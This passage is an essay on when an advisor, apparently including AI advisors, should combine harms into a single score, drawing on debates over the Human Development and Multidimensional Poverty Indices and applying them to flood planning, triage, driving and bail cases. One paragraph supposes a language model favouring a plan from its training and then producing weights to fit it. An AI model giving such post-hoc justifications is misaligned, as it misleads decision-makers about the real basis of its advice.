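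Heinzerling's other objections concern values. The study counts years of life, so saving an old person counts for less than saving a young one. It also discounts future years by 5% annually, so the last of 42 years saved counts as about an eighth of a year. It leaves out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems, as Tengs acknowledged. All these choices make controls on toxic substances look less worthwhile, since such controls often prevent cancers late in life and also protect wildlife. The study is good evidence that inconsistent spending costs lives, but an agency that followed its ranking would drop a rule that saves few people but protects a lot of wetland.

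### What a headline number is good for

Mahbub ul Haq, the economist who created the Human Development Index, wanted a single number as crude as national income but one that took more account of health and schooling. Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, grants that the index made many people more aware of what income doesn't measure. The World Bank's *Can an index ever be a good measure of social inclusion?*, a blog post by someone who dislikes indices, credits it with pushing countries to do more on health and education.

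In 2009, a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi advised the French president on better measures of progress than GDP. In passages that Fleurbaey quotes, the commission complained that dashboards lack "the powerful attraction of a single headline figure". It also doubted composite indices, because their makers seldom spell out or justify the value judgements that the weights imply, even when the weights themselves are not hidden. It recommended that statistical offices publish the data people need to build several different indices.

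A single number can also draw attention to the wrong things. A cabinet minister told Ravallion that his president had ordered him to improve the country's low rank in the World Bank's Doing Business index. The minister picked a few indicators that he could change with simple legislation, and the rank rose markedly. He readily admitted that this was unlikely to help the country's development much.

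*Pointing the way* (El Kotob, 2025) compares an index to a stranger who points towards the road to Dubai, which helps a driver set off but not find the exits. A single total can draw the attention of voters and journalists, which is a reason to publish one for them. That is hardly a reason to give one to a mayor who is already considering three flood plans.

### A child's death and a dirt floor

Ravallion argued with Sabina Alkire in 2010 about whether to add up different kinds of poverty. Alkire had helped create the Multidimensional Poverty Index, which combines ten signs of household deprivation. Health, education and living standards each get a third of the weight. Each of the two health indicators therefore gets 1/6, and each of the six living standards indicators gets 1/18, so three deprivations in living standards count as much as one in health.

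Ravallion (2010), in *Guest Blog*, pointed out that the index treats the death of a child as equivalent to having a dirt floor, cooking with wood, and owning no radio, television, telephone, bike or car. He accepted that governments sometimes have to make such judgements, but wanted them to do so openly and for their own country, rather than have the judgements "buried in some aggregate index".

Alkire (2010), in *The co-creator of the UN's new Multidimensional Poverty Index*, replied that her team had published the weights, so anyone could recalculate the index with different ones. She argued that policymakers already weigh trade-offs in practice, so explicit weights can start a useful public debate. She added that if 30% of people are malnourished and 30% of children are out of school, the separate figures don't show whether the same families suffer both.

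Alkire is right that the weights were public, but Ravallion still had to do arithmetic to work out how the index weighed the child against the dirt floor. Most readers can't tell from a published weight of one third what they are trading for what. Her point about overlap is good, but reporting overlap doesn't require a total. Alkire and Robles (2016), in *Measuring Multidimensional Poverty*, compare methods for 101 developing countries and describe overlapping deprivations separately from the index. A flood advisor could also report how many displaced households would lose a relative.

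Alkire's example from Kenya shows why the components of a score matter. Among the Masai, 96% of people are poor by her index, and the poor are deprived in 62% of the weighted indicators on average. For the Somali, the figures are 88% and 67%. The index multiplies the two percentages, so both groups score roughly 0.6. But the Somali are worse off in education and child mortality, and the Masai in malnutrition and living standards, so the same aid would not suit both. Alkire values the index partly because users can break it down like this. Fleurbaey agrees that a total without its components is of little use to a decision-maker.

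### Four questions in order

These arguments support giving a total in some situations and not in others. An advisor can tell them apart by asking:

1. Does one option win on every harm?
2. Does one option win under all acceptable weights?
3. Has someone entitled to set the weights set them, for this kind of case?
4. Is the decision too fast or too frequent to refer back to a person?

The advisor should stop at the first yes and recommend an option. If every answer is no, it should withhold the total and report the harms separately. Asking the questions in this order keeps the advisor from using more value judgements than it needs. It needs no weights to recommend a plan that is best on every harm, and only a range of acceptable weights to recommend one that is best throughout that range.

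Even when one plan is best on every listed harm, the list may be incomplete. The plan that is best on deaths, homes and wetland might cost twice as much as the others. Reporting those three harms separately would leave out cost too. The advisor should name the harms it compared, so that the mayor can notice that cost is missing.

To find the acceptable weights for a whole society, Fleurbaey suggests building a separate index for each reasonable school of thought, including egalitarianism, libertarianism, meritocracy and utilitarianism. He would exclude views that are incoherent or racist. If all the indices favour the same policy, the government can adopt it without settling the argument between the schools.

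Whoever decides what counts as reasonable can determine the result, as the flood plans showed. So the advisor should use a wide range until the mayor or the council sets one. At worst, the mayor will miss a recommendation she could have had.

A single score can be the better advice when its weights come from someone entitled to set them. Heys (2024), in *Composite indices*, concludes from British experience that a composite index has value when its weights represent society's preferences. Ravallion, in *On multidimensional indices of poverty*, argues that the weights in a poverty index should be consistent with the well-informed choices of poor people. Both conditions are hard to meet. But a council can have the authority to set the weights for flood schemes even when residents disagree about them.

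A council with the authority to set the rates could still set terrible ones, but voters can question the council and replace it, which they can't do with a software vendor. The rates must also fit the case. A city that has adopted a dollar value per death for road repairs has not agreed to a price for wetland. And nobody can set rates for harms they have no right to trade off, so a patient can accept a risk to her own health but not to her neighbour's.

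An urgent decision can justify using a single score if waiting would do more harm than choosing by the wrong weights. The advisor should check whether it would, because any vendor can call a decision urgent and many systems are fast only because someone designed them that way. Even then, speed only excuses the advisor from consulting someone about each case. The people who run the system have time to get its weights approved before they switch it on. If they haven't, they should treat the total as a stopgap and record each harm separately so that somebody with authority can review the trade-offs.

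A mayor who gets no total may weigh the harms less consistently than a formula would, or change her criteria to favor a plan she already likes. Both problems are good reasons for her to decide in advance how much each harm counts relative to the others. The advisor can then use her weights to give her a total, but neither problem justifies the advisor choosing the weights itself.

### What to disclose with a total

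An advisor that gives a total should show the separate harms just as prominently. It should state the exchange rates in units that people understand, say who set them and for what, and list the important harms it left out. It should also say what would change the result. In *Newsweek*'s 2010 ranking of the world's best countries, Finland came first, but Ravallion found that it dropped to 17th if he put all the weight on health. He praises the OECD's Better Life Index, whose website lets visitors choose their own weights.

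If the council had set rates for flood schemes, the disclosure could be short:

> Plan A comes first under the council's rates for flood schemes, which treat one death as equal to 80 displaced households or 35 hectares of wetland. Plan B would come first if one death were equal to fewer than 25 hectares and the rate for households stayed the same. This comparison leaves out injuries and building costs.

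Plan B causes four more deaths than Plan A and displaces 800 more households, which count as ten deaths, for a total of 14. B saves 350 hectares, which gives the figure of 25 hectares for each of the 14.

Some advisors give a category instead of a score, such as "poor" or "high risk". *Counting-based multidimensional poverty identification* argues that the weights in indices like Alkire's don't reliably reflect how important each dimension is. It proposes describing the rule for who counts as poor by listing the smallest combinations of deprivations that qualify someone. In the 2010 index, one of these was a child's death together with a malnourished family member, which a reader can judge without knowing any weights.

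### "What would you do?"

A mayor who has read the whole flood table may still ask the advisor, "What would you do?" The advisor withheld a total on the basis of the four questions, but now the mayor, who has the authority to decide, is asking for a recommendation.

The advisor could refuse to give a verdict. That would avoid swaying her, which is a real danger, as the bracket experiment showed. But she can get a verdict from another language model in seconds, probably without any exchange rates. Refusing makes sense mainly when the person asking is not allowed to delegate the choice, such as a judge who must make her own finding about whether a defendant is dangerous.

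A better first reply is a conditional recommendation that states which value judgement would favour each plan. It turns her question into one that she, rather than the advisor, can answer. But she may have already read this in the advisor's report and still be unable to decide, in which case repeating it would amount to a refusal.

If she asks again, the advisor should give a verdict with its weights stated. GiveWell, which recommends charities, works this way. It estimates what each outcome costs, such as about $7,000 to prevent the death of a child under five with malaria nets, and then uses explicit moral weights to reach an overall comparison. A donor who disagrees with the weights can see why she might give elsewhere. The flood advisor could write:

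> Plan A is the better choice if one death counts as much as 80 displaced households or 35 hectares of wetland. You haven't given any rates, so I assumed, as a starting point, that the gap between the best and worst plans matters equally for each outcome. If you think one death is equivalent to fewer than 25 hectares of wetland, Plan B is the better choice.

A language model might favour Plan A because of its training and then produce weights that fit, so the weights in such a reply may not be the reason for the recommendation. To prevent this, the model should give the weights first, and ordinary software should then calculate the ranking from them, much as ParetoChat does.

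### Five cases

Suppose a buyer is choosing between two washing machines. One costs €500 and uses €60 of electricity a year, while the other costs €700, uses €45 a year and is much quieter. Over ten years they cost €1,100 and €1,150. The advisor can add the price and the electricity together because both are in money and the buyer pays both. The first machine is cheaper and the second is quieter, so the choice depends on whether quiet is worth €50 to her. If she has already said she would pay up to €100 for it, she has set the weight herself, and the advisor should recommend the quieter machine. If she wants a quick pick, she can let the advisor choose, since the worst she risks is a noisy machine.

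**Emergency triage.** Suppose missing an emergency is as bad as k needless trips to hospital, and p is the probability that a caller has an emergency. Staying at home then has an expected harm of p × k, and going has an expected harm of 1 − p. The caller should go if:

p > 1 / (k + 1)

If k is 19, the threshold is 5%, and if k is 99, it is 1%. A caller with a 20% risk should go to hospital under any k in that range, so the advisor can say so without choosing one. At 3%, the answer depends on k, which the health service should have set in advance for that kind of clinic and patient. If it hasn't, a caller who may be having a stroke can't wait for it to do so, so the advisor should err towards hospital and give its verdict before the explanation. A caller with a sore wrist has time to hear the risk and decide for herself whether it justifies a night in a waiting room.

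Before a trip, a self-driving car's navigation screen acts as an advisor. It may offer a main road that takes 25 minutes and a shortcut past a school that takes 20. The passenger can trade her own time against a toll, but the children bear the risk on the shortcut, so she isn't entitled to set the exchange rate between her time and their safety. A road authority is entitled to set it, and could close the street to through traffic at certain hours. Once the car is moving, its software chooses between paths too quickly to consult anyone, so it needs a combined score. Its engineers have time to submit the exchange rates in that score to a regulator beforehand, and they can report injuries, near misses and delays separately afterwards.

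At a pretrial hearing, release with text reminders may be the best option for Adams under all acceptable weights, because his main risk is missing court and his risk of a new arrest is only 2%. Brown's case is harder because his risk of a new arrest is 28%, but detention would take away weeks of his freedom and perhaps his job. A local matrix may set a level of supervision, but it can't replace the separate findings on flight and danger that the law requires. The hearing may last only a few minutes, but the judge is already there and can read two percentages in seconds. Instead of a total score, the advisor should report Brown's risk of missing court, his risk of each kind of arrest, the likely length of detention, and how much each condition of release would reduce each risk.

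No flood plan is best on every harm, and Plan A is best under all the weights the mayor finds acceptable only if that range is narrow. If the range is wide, the advisor should give her the deaths, households and hectares for each plan and leave out the 0.333, because nobody has set exchange rates for the city's flood schemes and she has months to decide.
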